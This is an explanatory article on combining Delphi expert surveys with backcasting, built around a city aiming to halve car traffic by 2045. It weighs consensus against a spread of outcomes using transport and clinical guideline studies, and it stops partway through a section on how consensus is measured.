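# Delphi backcasting: should expert scenario exercises seek consensus or a spread of outcomes?

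## What Delphi studies and backcasting are

A Delphi study surveys experts in two or more rounds. Between rounds, each expert sees the others' anonymous answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Backcasting is a planning method that starts with a chosen future end state and works back to the steps needed to reach it. Researchers can combine the two by describing an end state and asking a panel, over several rounds, which measures (actions, policies or technical steps) could help reach it. Most people who run such exercises try to bring the panel to agreement, but others set out to record a range of futures, or a range of measures that might work.

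Suppose a city wants to halve its car traffic by 2045 and asks twenty experts how it could. In the first round, twelve propose a charge for driving into the centre. The other eight think a charge would mostly push cars into the suburbs, and would rather build tram lines and remove parking spaces. The organisers send everyone a summary of the answers and reasons. They could then run further rounds until perhaps sixteen of the twenty support one package, which would give the city council a clear recommendation. Or they could describe both routes and the assumptions on which each depends, which would give the council more to consider but no single package to approve. Which report would serve the city better depends largely on why the experts disagree, which the organisers can't learn from counting votes.

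The example is invented, but similar panels exist. McKiernan's *Delphi Method* describes an exercise on the future transport system of a large city. The exercise set up several panels, which included planners, technologists and climatologists as well as bus and train users, delivery drivers, employers and parents of schoolchildren.

### The Delphi study

*Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) defines a Delphi study by four features: anonymity, iteration, controlled feedback and a statistical summary of the group's answers. Anonymity means that panelists fill in their questionnaires alone and do not learn who gave which answer. Ideas should then be judged on their merits rather than on the rank of whoever proposed them, and loud or dogmatic members have less influence than they would in a committee. Iteration means that panelists answer the questionnaire more than once, so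 they can change their minds without losing face.

Controlled feedback is a summary of answers and reasons that the organisers choose and return to the panel between rounds. The simplest form is a single average. The classical form also shows the spread of answers and asks for the reasons behind extreme ones. For example, seven experts might estimate by how many per cent a road charge would cut traffic, and answer 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 60. The organisers send all seven the median (15), the lower and upper quartiles (10 and 25) and the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the answers), which is 15 percentage points. They also ask the experts who answered 5 and 60 to explain their answers. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, describes a version with four questionnaires in which anyone outside the interquartile range may either defend the answer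 or reconsider it. Rowe and Wright would collect reasons from every panelist, because people who give similar forecasts may have different reasons for them.

The statistical summary is usually the mean or median of the experts' last-round answers, weighted equally. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, lists three features of Delphi rather than Rowe and Wright's four, only because he treats the rounds as part of the feedback.

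None of these features requires the panel to agree. Rowe and Wright advise organisers to continue until the answers are stable, meaning they no longer change much between rounds, and note that this can happen while panel members still hold different views. McKiernan instead defines Delphi as a process in which questionnaires go round until the group reaches a common opinion. The dispute over the aim of a Delphi study is therefore partly about what the word means. Most studies adopt a consensus criterion, a rule for what counts as agreement, but a well-established variant called the policy Delphi is designed to bring out opposing positions.

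This leaning comes partly from the method's early history. The method originated at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the United States Air Force after the Second World War. RAND's analysts wanted to make forecasts in fields that did not yet have established scientific laws, and their probability models had little basis. Olaf Helmer and Nicholas Rescher later argued, in a paper that McKiernan summarises, that expert opinion is a legitimate source of data in such fields.

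In the founding experiment, in the early 1950s, Norman Dalkey and Helmer questioned seven people: four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. According to FactorDaily's *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?*, they asked how many 20-kiloton atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output to a quarter of its level at the time. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, and the last from 167 to 360, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* (which elsewhere gives the upper figure as 367). The ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest thus fell from 100 to just over 2. The report stayed secret for about ten years.

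The range narrowed sharply, and Dalkey found in later experiments at RAND that in most cases a wide first-round spread kept shrinking in the rounds that followed. In a few early applications, however, the answers gathered around two separate values, as though the panel had split into two schools of thought. The bombing experiment is good evidence that feedback can draw a panel together, but it provides no evidence on whether the final range was closer to the truth than the first, because there was never a real outcome to check it against.

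In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) aimed to obtain the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts. This was a sensible aim for their question, because it had one numerical answer, the organisers gave every panelist production figures and the locations of targets, and the wording left little doubt about what counted as success. Much of the later work used similar questions. Japan's science policy institute, NISTEP, has run Delphi surveys since 1971 on when particular innovations will arrive and how much they will matter (Daye, 2018). A question about how to halve a city's traffic, by contrast, has many possible answers, and some of the experts may not want the traffic halved. Dalkey's later definition of the method, in *Delphi*, allows for such questions because it describes a set of procedures for eliciting and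 refining a group's opinions and does not mention consensus.

### Backcasting

A scenario is a coherent account of how the future could unfold, offered without a claim that it will. In *Consolidating backcasting*, Kishita, Höjer and Quist (2024) use a classification that Börjeson and colleagues proposed in 2006, which groups futures studies by the question they answer. Predictive studies, which include ordinary forecasting, address what will happen. Explorative studies address what can happen, and typically produce a set of widely different futures against which an organisation can test its plans. Backcasting belongs to the third group, normative studies, which address how a specific target can be reached.

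A forecast for the city might be that car traffic will grow by 8 per cent by 2045 if present trends continue. An exploratory exercise might describe one future with very cheap self-driving taxis and another in which half the office jobs are done from home. A backcasting exercise starts from a 2045 in which traffic has halved. Participants work out what must have been in place by 2040 for that to happen, then by 2030, and so on back to the next budget.

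The end state in backcasting may be undesirable, in which case participants look for measures to avoid it. Participants also don't have to endorse the target. Kishita and colleagues note that normative scenarios in this sense are about meeting a goal, without any judgement on whether the goal is good. An expert who dislikes the idea of halving traffic can still give a competent answer on how to do it.

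Backcasting grew out of energy planning. Its forerunner was a style of technology forecasting from the late 1960s that started from needs and worked towards the technology that would meet them. After the oil crisis of 1973, Amory Lovins, an American energy analyst, set out a "soft energy path", and in 1977 he introduced the term "backward-looking analysis" for the reasoning behind it. John Robinson, a Canadian researcher, coined "energy backcasting" in 1982. Backcasting is attractive because forecasts of energy demand extend present habits into the future. Planners who rely on these forecasts tend to build for those habits and hardly consider routes that depart from them.

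From the mid-1980s, researchers extended backcasting to water, transport and other sustainability questions. In the early 1990s, groups in the Netherlands, Sweden and Canada began to involve stakeholders and ordinary citizens, partly to win commitment to the results. Kishita and colleagues count 753 papers on backcasting between 1973 and 2022 but concede that the term still has no standard meaning.

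Kishita and colleagues, drawing on Karl Dreborg's often-cited 1996 essay and later work, say that backcasting suits complex problems on which stakeholders' values conflict and which call for change to a whole system. Energy supply is the typical case, because replacing the infrastructure can take forty or fifty years. In a version of the method that Mattias Höjer and colleagues developed, the organisers ask whether the goal looks reachable without structural change before they begin any backward reasoning. If it does, ordinary planning is enough. For example, a 5 per cent cut in traffic probably needs some bus lanes and better-timed signals, while a 50 per cent cut probably needs a differently organised city.

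The complexity and conflicting values that make backcasting useful are also good reasons to expect a well-chosen panel to disagree. This makes it difficult to run a backcasting exercise as a Delphi study that seeks consensus.

### What a panel can agree on

The statement "the panel reached agreement" is incomplete unless it specifies what the panel agreed on. Experts may agree or differ on what will happen, which end state they want, and which measures would work. Settling one of these questions does little to settle the others.

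The twenty traffic experts might all expect car traffic to grow without new policy, while half of them regard this as a sign of prosperity and the other half as a failure. They might all want the halved traffic of 2045 and still split, as they did at the start, over road charges and trams. Experts can also agree on a measure but want different futures. A public health specialist and a haulage operator may both support a road charge, she because she wants fewer cars on the road and he because he wants the remaining road space for his lorries, but they would disagree about what the city should look like afterwards. A questionnaire that covered only measures would record them as being in full agreement.

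In backcasting, the organisers stipulate the end state, so the panel does not have to predict whether it will come about. But the panel still faces the uncertainty of forecasting the effects of particular measures. For example, a panellist who says that a road charge would help halve traffic is making a conditional forecast about how drivers would respond if the city introduced the charge.

### Where disagreement comes from

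Experts may give different answers because they misread the question, saw different evidence, or hold different causal models or values. Further rounds of discussion can do a lot to address some of these causes but very little to address others.

Disagreements caused by misreadings are the easiest to resolve. "Halve car traffic" could refer to the number of trips or to the distance driven. If half of a city's car trips were shorter than three kilometres but made up only 15 per cent of the distance driven, a plan that moved all of them to bicycles would halve the number of trips but fall far short of halving the distance. Two experts who agreed on every fact could still argue about this plan for several rounds, until the question was reworded to specify which measure it meant.

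Discussion also tends to resolve disagreements that come from differences in evidence, provided that the evidence exists and the panelists who have it can share it. If only one panelist knows the results of a road charge in a comparable city, the others can learn them from feedback that includes her reasons, but not from a median alone. Rowe and Wright hold that exchange between experts can reduce errors that come from misunderstanding or incomplete knowledge.

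Disagreements about causal models are harder to resolve. One expert may believe that traffic expands to fill the available road space, so closing a lane makes some trips disappear, while another believes the same drivers will take the next street. Both may have studied the same traffic counts. Through discussion, they can find where they disagree and sometimes identify an observation that would show who is right, such as the effect of a trial closure. Until someone makes that observation, another round mostly gives each side a chance to restate its case.

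More information may not help at all to resolve disagreements about values. A panelist who puts clean air first and one who puts the freedom to drive first can understand each other perfectly and still want different cities. They may reach a compromise, and a council may welcome it, but it would be the result of negotiation rather than a shared expert finding.

Rowe and Wright's advice fits this fourfold distinction well, though they do not draw it themselves. They write that it would be a mistake to hold more rounds to try to force a consensus if panelists have fundamental grounds for their divergent forecasts. But organisers cannot tell from the numbers why panelists disagree. If the spread shrinks between rounds, panelists may have cleared up a misreading or learned something. Some may also have moved towards the median under group pressure, which Rowe and Wright warn that purely statistical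 feedback can encourage. Organisers can distinguish these explanations only by reading the panelists' written reasons, and many studies collect few of them.

### Why transformative AI is a hard case

Transformative AI is AI that would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The definition doesn't specify which systems would have this effect, how quickly, or who would benefit.

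In theory, the subject suits both methods. It is complex, involves conflicting values and entails change to whole systems, which are the conditions Kishita and colleagues set for backcasting. McKiernan recommends expert panels for technological upheavals, arguing that probability models work poorly when the underlying nature of a phenomenon changes. But he also warns that experts struggle with major structural change, because each tends not to see beyond their own speciality.

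The task is much harder for AI than for the city. A council can state its end state as a number, but experts on AI may not agree on what a good outcome is, so the exercise can run into a conflict of values before anyone has proposed a measure. There is also little evidence to use, because past events are at best loose analogies. Traffic experts with rival causal models can ask the city to close a lane for six months and count the cars, but no one can run a small, reversible trial of a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

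## How a backcasting Delphi study is run

No standard procedure exists for combining Delphi with backcasting, but organisers face much the same decisions whatever the topic. Kishita and colleagues group backcasting decisions under four questions: when, which, how and what. "When" covers the problem, the target, the time horizon and who needs to take part. "Which" covers the type of backcasting. Goal-oriented projects concentrate on what a future that meets the target would look like, and path-oriented projects on how to get there. "How" covers the sequence of steps and the tools, such as workshops, computer models or a Delphi panel. "What" covers the results, which may include scenarios, proposals and what the participants learned. Organisers generally have to go back and forth between these questions. For example, a long sequence of steps may be impractical if the panel consists of busy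 officials.

Kishita and colleagues list both creating a shared vision and highlighting conflicts between goals as possible objectives. Organisers can end up pursuing one or the other without deciding to, through small choices about whom to invite, how to word a question and what to send back to the panel. The city that wants to halve its car traffic by 2045 would face such choices at every step.

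### Choosing the end state

Many different future cities could meet a target such as halving car traffic. In one, people still live in the suburbs and take trams to work. In another, they have moved closer to their jobs and mostly walk. Either the organisers or the panel must write these descriptions.

Mattias Höjer took the first course in the 1990s, in a study of transport telematics, the use of computing and telecommunications to guide traffic and inform travellers. *Options for Transport Telematics* (Höjer 2018) lists the four technical scenarios he wrote: car pooling, dynamic route choice, extended public transport and a dual-mode vehicle system. Dual-mode vehicles are private cars that can also run on automatic guideways. According to the summary of his thesis, *What is the Point of IT?*, about 100 experts then judged the scenarios in a two-round survey.

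Höjer (1998), in *Transport telematics in urban systems*, concentrates on three of the four scenarios. Panellists from 20 countries assessed each scenario's feasibility and effects. Most saw substantial potential for limiting certain transport problems if cities introduced telematics broadly. A majority favoured the scenario with extended public transport information, although its environmental gains came with longer and less comfortable trips.

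Höjer wrote several scenarios to keep more than one end state under consideration, but he summarised the experts' judgement of them as a majority view. A city can't tell from a majority for one scenario whether the other experts preferred a different one or doubted that any would work, and it would want to know this before spending money.

When organisers write the end states, every panelist judges the same descriptions, so their answers are easy to compare. But the panel can choose only among futures the organisers thought of. In a study of telematics, for example, the panel could hardly have chosen a city that had cut traffic by closing its centre to cars, without any electronics. Zimmermann, Darkow and von der Gracht also started from a technology in their study of electric mobility in Germany. Kishita and colleagues cite that study and Höjer's as examples of Delphi consultation in backcasting.

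A study can also start with the panel. Stephenson, Spector and colleagues, in *Deep Interventions for a Sustainable Transport Future*, describe a two-stage Delphi study on the Tel Aviv area by Shiftan and colleagues. The experts rated how probable and how desirable policy measures were, and the researchers built two scenarios from the ratings. The desired scenario had a highly developed public transport system, high parking fees and congestion charges. The organisers or a second panel can then work back from a scenario like this. This approach gives the panel more freedom, but the organisers have to turn ratings and comments into a coherent future, and much of the result depends on how they do it.

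Stephenson and colleagues mixed the two orders in their own four-round Delphi on New Zealand's transport system in 2014. They took a list of features of a sustainable transport system from an earlier international panel and asked the New Zealand experts how far they agreed with each. At least 90 per cent agreed on an integrated system of transport modes in urban areas of more than 100,000 people, and on tickets valid across all modes. Opinions were more evenly spread on electrifying the whole railway and on biofuels for freight and long-distance travel.

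Organisers who want agreement can build the end state from the features that nearly everyone accepts. It will be easy to defend but may not be very specific, since accepted features such as integrated ticketing are compatible with almost any future. Organisers who want a range can write two or more versions that share the accepted features but differ on the contested ones, such as one version of 2045 with electric freight trains and another with lorries running on biofuel.

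### Recruiting the panel

The choice of experts largely determines whether a panel can agree. Melander (2018), in *Scenario Development in Transport Studies*, reviewed Delphi studies that developed transport scenarios and advises researchers to consider how the experts' backgrounds affect the chances of consensus. Twenty traffic engineers from the same ministry will probably agree sooner than a mixed group, so a council should give their agreement less weight.

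The New Zealand organisers looked for people who worked in transport and had experience and expertise. The country is small enough that they knew many of the leading specialists by name, so they invited them and asked them to nominate others. In total, 86 people took part in at least one round. The 42 who answered the last round had an average of 14.5 years of experience. Eleven worked for government transport agencies, nine in independent research, seven in non-governmental organisations, six at universities, five in industry, and four in other fields such as consultancy and advocacy.

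This is a respectable spread, but people tend to nominate colleagues whose work they value, so a panel that grows by nomination can end up agreeing because its members share the same professional networks. With only five people from industry, the results are also weak evidence of what hauliers or car importers would accept.

It is also unclear whether only professionals should count as experts. Stephenson and colleagues cite a British study by Xenias and Whitmarsh, which found that transport experts and the public wanted much the same future but differed on how to reach it. The public preferred making the alternatives to driving more attractive, while the experts gave priority to measures imposed from above, such as charges. If the city recruited only professionals, its panel might well agree on a road charge that most of the people paying it would reject.

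In *Essentials for Transit-Oriented Development Planning*, Nelson and Niles proposed a "Backcasting Delphi" for American cities that want to concentrate homes and shops around transit stations. They would include commercial developers and the managers who choose sites for chain stores as equals of the transport planners, who on their own might agree on a scheme that no retailer would join. They reason that four out of five trips are for purposes other than work, so such a plan depends heavily on where retailers open shops.

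Nelson and Niles want their mixed panel to continue until it reaches consensus on a feasible scenario. This will be hard because each group they add has its own idea of what is feasible. Their proposal may still work if the panel only has to agree on feasibility. A store manager and an environmental campaigner might agree that a station area can't support a supermarket without a car park, even if they disagree about whether to build one.

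Diverse recruitment can also help a backcasting study avoid linear projections of the present, the habit that backcasting is meant to break. Nogués, González-González and colleagues (2023), in *Planning policies for the driverless city using backcasting and the participatory Q-Methodology*, point out that experts and stakeholders may fall back on such projections, and suggest that a wide group of citizens can supply more varied ideas. Citizens may know less about what a tram line costs, so it makes sense to ask them about the end state and the acceptability of measures, and leave the costing to engineers.

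### Writing the first questionnaire

The panel supplies the ideas in an open first round. The New Zealand organisers asked their 75 first-round participants which trends, innovations and sudden "step changes" could move the transport system away from business as usual. For the second round, they listed only the ideas that at least two people had mentioned.

The two-mention rule keeps the questionnaire short, and some such rule is probably unavoidable when 75 people write freely. But the other experts never see an idea that only one of them mentioned. This may be a small loss in ordinary forecasting, but backcasting looks for routes that current planning overlooks, so an idea that only one person had could be the most useful. If the city wanted a range, it could merge duplicates and keep everything else, though the second questionnaire would be longer and probably get fewer replies.

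Some studies narrow the list much further. Hirschhorn, in *En route to better public transport performance*, used a first round for brainstorming, a second for narrowing down and a third for a constant-sum rating, in which each panelist divides a fixed number of points among the items. This forces panelists to set priorities, because any points they give to trams, for example, are no longer available for cycle paths. The rating produces a clear ranking, but panelists cannot give points to an item dropped in the second round, even if they supported it.

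Closed questions save the organisers from sorting free text, but they are more likely to lead the panel. Even statements that come from panelists can be loaded. In their third round, the New Zealand organisers asked whether panelists agreed with the sentence "We should not be undertaking a massive motorway building program", which they had adapted from a participant's comment. Most agreed, but someone who favours a few new motorways could also object to a "massive" programme, so it is hard to tell from the answers how much the panel opposed road building.

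Small differences in wording can change a panel's answers, as happened with rail freight. The panel strongly supported moving a much higher proportion of freight by rail, but views were more evenly spread on "using electrified rail rather than roads for freight transport", which adds electrification and seems to exclude lorries altogether. If the organisers had used only one wording, they would have reported either broad support for rail freight or a mixed response.

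A good question in a backcasting Delphi also separates forecasts from preferences. "Should the city introduce a road charge?" mixes the two. The organisers could instead ask: "Suppose the city introduces a charge of six euros a day in 2030. By how much would the distance driven in the whole urban area change by 2035, and why?" Panelists can answer this whether they support or oppose the charge, and if their answers differ, their reasons should show which assumption they disagree on. The organisers can ask separately whether the panelists would want the charge.

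### Returning feedback and revising answers

Twelve of the city's experts favour a road charge and eight favour trams. The organisers could report only that 60 per cent support a charge and ask the others whether they want to reconsider. Or they could send everyone the best case for each side and the point on which the two sides disagree. Panelists on both sides would then have an argument to answer, and a few might change their minds in either direction.

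The New Zealand organisers picked comments from the second round, deliberately including some that seemed likely to divide the panel, and asked everyone to respond on a five-point scale. Some comments caused little division. For example, most experts rejected the claim that current trends and new technologies would produce a resilient transport system without intervention. Opinion was much more evenly spread on others, such as whether it was far more important to make petrol and diesel vehicles more efficient than to expect many people to switch to electric and hybrid ones.

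Stephenson and colleagues published the spread of answers to the question about vehicles without asking it again, because they had set out to build neither scenarios nor consensus on particular measures. A team seeking consensus would normally have sent the question back for another round. Stephenson and colleagues asked something new in each round: what might change, how likely that was, what needed to change, and finally what the government should do. This let the panel cover a lot in four rounds. But it was a loose form of Delphi, because the experts had little occasion to revise an earlier answer, so the results can't show whether the feedback changed anyone's mind.

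Drop-out is a problem in almost any study with several rounds. The New Zealand panel shrank from 75 people in the first round to 67, 55 and then 42. Stephenson and colleagues were pleased to keep more than half, given how much work the questionnaires took. Because the questions differed between rounds, the main drawback was that fewer people were left to propose measures at the end.

In a study that repeats its questions, drop-out can do more harm, because it can be mistaken for agreement. If five of the city's eight tram supporters get tired of defending their view and stop replying, the twelve supporters of the charge go from 60 per cent of the panel to 80 per cent, without anyone changing their mind. With a consensus criterion of 75 per cent, the organisers would declare agreement. They can guard against this by comparing the rounds only for people who answered both, and by including the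 arguments of those who left when they give feedback. It also helps to ask people why they are leaving.

### Working back from the end state

The clearest example of working back from a numerical target is the OECD's Environmentally Sustainable Transport project, although it was not a Delphi study. Its aim was to describe a transport system whose emissions had fallen by 80 to 90 per cent. Geurs and van Wee (2004) describe the Dutch part of the project in *Backcasting as a Tool for Sustainable Transport Policy Making*. They relied on brainstorming sessions with experts, existing literature and model simulations, and adjusted their scenario by trial and error until it met the targets.

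The project based its emission targets on international health and environmental guidelines, without considering what seemed politically possible. By 2030, carbon dioxide emissions from transport had to be 80 per cent below their 1990 level, and emissions of nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds 90 per cent below. Geurs and van Wee then projected existing trends to 2030 to see how far emissions would be from these targets. Because traffic was growing, carbon dioxide emissions would have to be 85 to 90 per cent below the projected level.

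Each country team wrote three scenarios that met the targets, one with only technological changes, one with only changes in mobility and one that combined them. Geurs and van Wee developed the combined scenario in detail because they thought technology alone was very unlikely to be enough. In their scenario for 2030, the Dutch drive half as much as under business as usual, in cars about 80 per cent more fuel-efficient than those of the early 2000s, and air travel is about 75 per cent lower. Technology and changes in behaviour each account for about half of the cut in carbon dioxide.

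In outline, Geurs and van Wee followed seven steps that John Robinson published in 1990. The analyst decides on the purpose of the study, sets targets, describes the present system, makes assumptions about outside factors such as economic growth, builds the scenario, works out what its implementation would require and assesses its impacts. If the results don't fit the targets, the analyst returns to the earlier steps. Geurs and van Wee thought that this outline paid too little attention to timing, so they added a time path for each policy instrument. They assumed that the instrument would have its full effect in 2030 and calculated backwards to find when work on it had to begin. Subtracting the durations they assumed from 2030 gives these approximate dates:

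| Type of instrument | Preparation | Time to take effect | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulations and information | about 5 years, less for easy cases | 1 to 5 years | 2020 to 2024 |
| Replacement of all road vehicles | about 5 years | up to 15 years | about 2010 |
| Land use and infrastructure | about 5 years | 15 to 20 years | 2005 to 2010 |

The paper appeared in 2004, so on the longer estimates the Netherlands had about a year to start changing where it built homes and offices. A forecast would hardly have revealed this, because nothing about Dutch traffic in 2004 made land-use policy look urgent. Geurs and van Wee concluded that the targets did not seem realistic in the political, economic and societal context of the time. The exercise was still useful because it identified which changes would have to come first if that context shifted.

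A Delphi panel can do this by estimating how long each milestone would take to reach and identifying what could prevent it. Suppose a city wants a tram network by 2045. The panel's median estimate for building it is ten years, but a quarter of the panel expects fifteen or more. If the city plans on the median and starts in 2035, a quarter of its experts expect the network to be at least five years late. Starting in 2030 would allow fifteen years. The upper end of the range is therefore often more useful than the middle for setting start dates, and persuading the panel to agree on ten years would hide the longer estimates that the city needs.

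Summarizing the obstacles that panelists name takes the same care. If one expert thinks the tram network will fail for lack of money and another thinks residents will block it in court, both could accept "implementation difficulties" as a summary, but it would be too vague to be useful.

### Assembling measures into packages

A single measure seldom achieves an ambitious end state, so the last step is to combine measures into a package. In the Dutch study, Geurs and van Wee built theirs around tradable permits for carbon dioxide. Every resident would receive a free yearly budget, enough for about 8,000 kilometres in a fuel-efficient hybrid or 1,400 in a conventional car, and could buy or sell permits. The package would rely on fuel taxes and road pricing until the permits took over after 2015. Other measures, such as building homes closer to jobs and improving cycle paths, would make it easier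 to stay within the budget.

The measures in this package work together because two people designed it around one central idea. If a panel votes on measures one at a time, the ones it chooses may conflict. For example, most of the city's experts might support a road charge that pays for new buses, and most might also support removing most of the parking in the centre. Each measure might work well alone, but together they could leave too few drivers paying the charge to fund the buses. Organisers who want a single package should therefore ask the panel to judge it as a whole.

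The New Zealand organisers deliberately left the package loose. Their third round produced ten priority areas, including public transport investment, urban form, cycling infrastructure and road pricing. In the fourth round, the 42 remaining experts described in their own words what the government should do about at least three of them. Two of the researchers sorted the replies independently, and the team grouped the proposals under six themes: legislation, sources of funding, allocation of funding, infrastructure, economic instruments and education. The most common proposal, from 28 people, was to change the criteria for allocating transport money. The team also kept ideas that only one person suggested, such as paying for cycling and walking schemes partly from the health budget and taxing cyclists for their own lanes.

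Counts from an open round can understate support for a measure. Fourteen people, a third of the panel, proposed road pricing, but when the organisers had asked directly in the previous round, at least two thirds agreed with charges that vary by time of day. The panels weren't identical and the questions differed somewhat, but the main reason for the gap is probably that people who write freely about three topics leave out many measures they support.

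Stephenson and colleagues had looked for a set of practical tools and were surprised by how many experts wanted the government to change its own laws, funding rules and agencies. They grouped these proposals as "deep" interventions, without which cycle lanes or charging points would have only partial effects. So even this study ended with a common message, but the organisers found it by sorting the range of proposals, and no expert had to give one up.

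A middle course is to look for groups of panelists who favour similar combinations of measures. Nogués and colleagues asked 20 citizens and 10 experts to rank 41 measures for a city with driverless cars. They analysed the rankings with the Q-method, a statistical technique that groups people who rank a set of statements similarly. They found two viewpoints, one centred on walking and a more compact city, the other on development around public transport and new networks of green space. Support for regulation to discourage private cars was fairly low. The sample is too small to show how common each view is among residents, but a council could turn each into a package of measures and estimate its cost.

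The organisers then still have to find out how each package would fare if the future turned out differently from the one they assumed.

### What real-time Delphi changes

A study in rounds is slow. The New Zealand one took from May to September, and the organisers had to summarise the answers from each round before starting the next. Real-time Delphi replaces the rounds with a website that stays open for a set period. A panelist answers a question and immediately sees the current median, the interquartile range and the reasons others have given. The panelist can revise the answer at once or return days later, when the figures may have changed. Murray Turoff ran an early online conference of this kind around 1972, and Theodore Gordon and Adam Pease published the modern version in 2006, after the American defence research agency DARPA had funded work on collecting judgements faster.

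The format suits large panels in different time zones, and it removes the formal breaks between rounds, when people tend to leave. But some participants still drop out by answering on the first day and never returning. They have seen almost none of the other answers, yet in the final data they look the same as participants who read everything and kept their original answers, so organisers need to record who came back.

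They also lose the pause in which they could merge duplicate ideas, reword a bad question or pick out a contentious comment. This matters a lot for backcasting because someone has to turn the early answers into end states before the panel can work back from them. One solution is to run two real-time surveys, one for the end states and one for the measures, with a few weeks of editing in between.

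Heiko von der Gracht, who co-wrote the German electric mobility study, built a real-time platform, and he and his colleagues found that real-time studies gave results comparable to those of conventional rounds. But the display can push people towards agreement. Many platforms flag an answer that falls outside the interquartile range and ask for a justification, so the quickest way to finish is to move towards the middle. Organisers who want a range can switch the flag off, ask everyone for reasons and show a histogram of all the answers. If the panel has split into two camps, the histogram will have two peaks, while the median may fall between them, where there are hardly any answers.

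## Why most panels aim at consensus, and how it is measured

Most organisers who steer a panel towards consensus do so because someone is waiting for a recommendation. A council that asks twenty experts how to halve its car traffic has one budget to spend, so it would like them to broadly agree on how to do it. There are good arguments for seeking consensus, though they apply better to some questions than to others. Whether a panel has reached consensus also depends on how the organisers measure it, because the same answers can pass one common test and fail another.

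### The case for agreement

Further rounds can clear up accidental disagreement, for instance when one expert assumes that new buses will come before a road charge and another doesn't. Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, tested a procedure in which a language model assisted small panels of experts. They classed such disagreement as "conditional consensus" when the experts' ratings varied but their written reasons pointed to the same conditions. Listing these experts as opponents would have been misleading. However, the method is weakened by its reliance on a single facilitator to decide which disagreements were of this kind.

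A council can also act more easily on a single answer. If the panel hands over three packages, someone still has to choose between them, probably a councillor who knows less about traffic than the experts do. *Consensus on Recommended Functions of a Smart Home System*, a study of equipment for people with heart failure, gives a similar reason for its method. Where published information is inadequate or missing, consensus methods draw on experts' insights to make a decision possible. This argument is strong when the remaining disagreement is technical, but weaker when the experts differ over values, since voters elect councillors partly to settle such differences.

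Agreement carries authority too. Drivers who dislike a road charge can wave away one professor, but sixteen experts out of twenty, from different professions and answering anonymously, are harder to dismiss. Readers are right to give such agreement some weight, because people who make independent errors seldom all make the same one. (Whether several rounds of feedback make a panel more accurate is a separate question.)

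Finally, people who share a goal may find it easier to carry out a plan. A tram network needs the council, the operator and the national government to stick to roughly the same plan through several elections. *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research* (Birko, Dove and Özdemir, 2015) quotes a 1975 paper by Adelson and Aroni, who thought that consensus on an image of the future might make that future easier to reach, or to avoid. The argument suits backcasting, in which an end state has to guide work over decades. But the people who most need to share the goal are those who will build and pay for the trams. Few of them sit on the panel, so agreement among the experts helps only if it persuades them.

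### Clinical guidelines

All four arguments hold in medicine, which may be why consensus is so well established there. Doctors have to treat patients whether or not good evidence exists, and a hospital works badly if every doctor follows a different protocol. *Delphi Consensus in Otolaryngology*, a review of studies on ear, nose and throat medicine, says that Delphi statements are often the only structured guidance in fields with little robust evidence.

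Crawford, Mackway-Jones and colleagues (2004), in *Delphi based consensus study into planning for chemical incidents*, put 322 statements to 39 experts over three rounds. The panel agreed on 183 of them, or 57 per cent. The criterion was strict, with 148 of these statements supported by more than 94 per cent of the panel and the other 35 by more than 89 per cent. The organisers took the unresolved areas to discussion groups at a conference and turned the results into guidance for hospitals and for the services that reach patients first. Such guidance is more useful to a hospital preparing for a chlorine leak than a list of opinions would be.

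Guideline panels often start from finished recommendations. For *Expert Consensus Develops Multidisciplinary Pathway for Cancer Pain Management in Italy*, a steering committee wrote statements about what doctors should do and set the threshold for consensus before the panel rated them. The committee could reword any statement that failed and put it to another vote. Rewording can clarify a statement but can also strip out its content. A panel might reject "the city should charge drivers six euros a day" but pass "the city should consider pricing measures". Speed and Metwally warn that pursuing consensus can push experts towards generalised statements like the second.

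Guidelines also differ from forecasts in what makes an answer correct. Some guideline questions have no right answer apart from the one the profession adopts. Shawahna, Masri and colleagues (2016), in *Medication administration errors from a nursing viewpoint*, asked 50 experts in Palestine which of 61 situations should count as an error in giving medicine. The panel included 50 of the situations, excluded three and left eight to depend on the circumstances. Researchers who use different definitions will report different error rates, so a common definition is useful even if another would have worked equally well. Agreement doesn't make a forecast correct in this way, since driverless taxis may still arrive in 2050 even if twenty experts agree on 2035.

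Doctors also apply a guideline to thousands of patients and can revise it if the results are poor, whereas a city will go through 2045 only once. A hospital can hardly follow two protocols for the same emergency, but a planner can prepare for several futures at once. The measures in a backcasting study fall between these two cases, because they are worded like clinical recommendations but rest on forecasts of their effects.

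### The main criteria

Even people who want consensus rarely demand unanimity. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a chapter in a forecasting textbook, tells organisers to repeat the rounds until the variability of the answers falls to a "satisfactory level", which it leaves them to define. Von der Gracht (2012), in *Consensus measurement in Delphi studies*, argues that organisers should measure consensus even though it is not the technique's aim. He found 15 types of measure for consensus or stability in the literature.

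The simplest criterion is the percentage of responding panelists who choose a category. Organisers can count a single category or combine two adjacent ones, usually "agree" and "strongly agree". Suppose nine of the city's twenty experts answer 4 on a five-point scale, seven answer 5 and four answer 2. Combining 4 and 5 gives 80 per cent agreement, while the largest single category has 45 per cent. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) reviews 287 health studies that sought consensus. Of these, 81 per cent used some form of percentage agreement; 45 per cent combined adjacent categories and 14 per cent counted a single one.

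The usual thresholds for consensus are 70, 75 and 80 per cent, with a median of 75, but the lowest in the review was 40 per cent. At that level, if twelve members of a panel of twenty supported a road charge and eight supported trams, each group would amount to a consensus. Some organisers grade the level of agreement instead. *A Delphi-method-based consensus guideline for definition of treatment-resistant depression for clinical trials* counts 95 per cent or more as strong consensus, 61 to 94 per cent as moderate and 51 to 60 per cent as weak. Under this scheme the road charge would have a weak consensus, even though eight of the twenty panellists preferred trams.

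A second criterion is the share of the panel within one point of the median. It allows for small differences in how people use the scale, since one person's 4 may be another's 5. But on a five-point scale with a median of 3, it counts 2, 3 and 4 as agreement.

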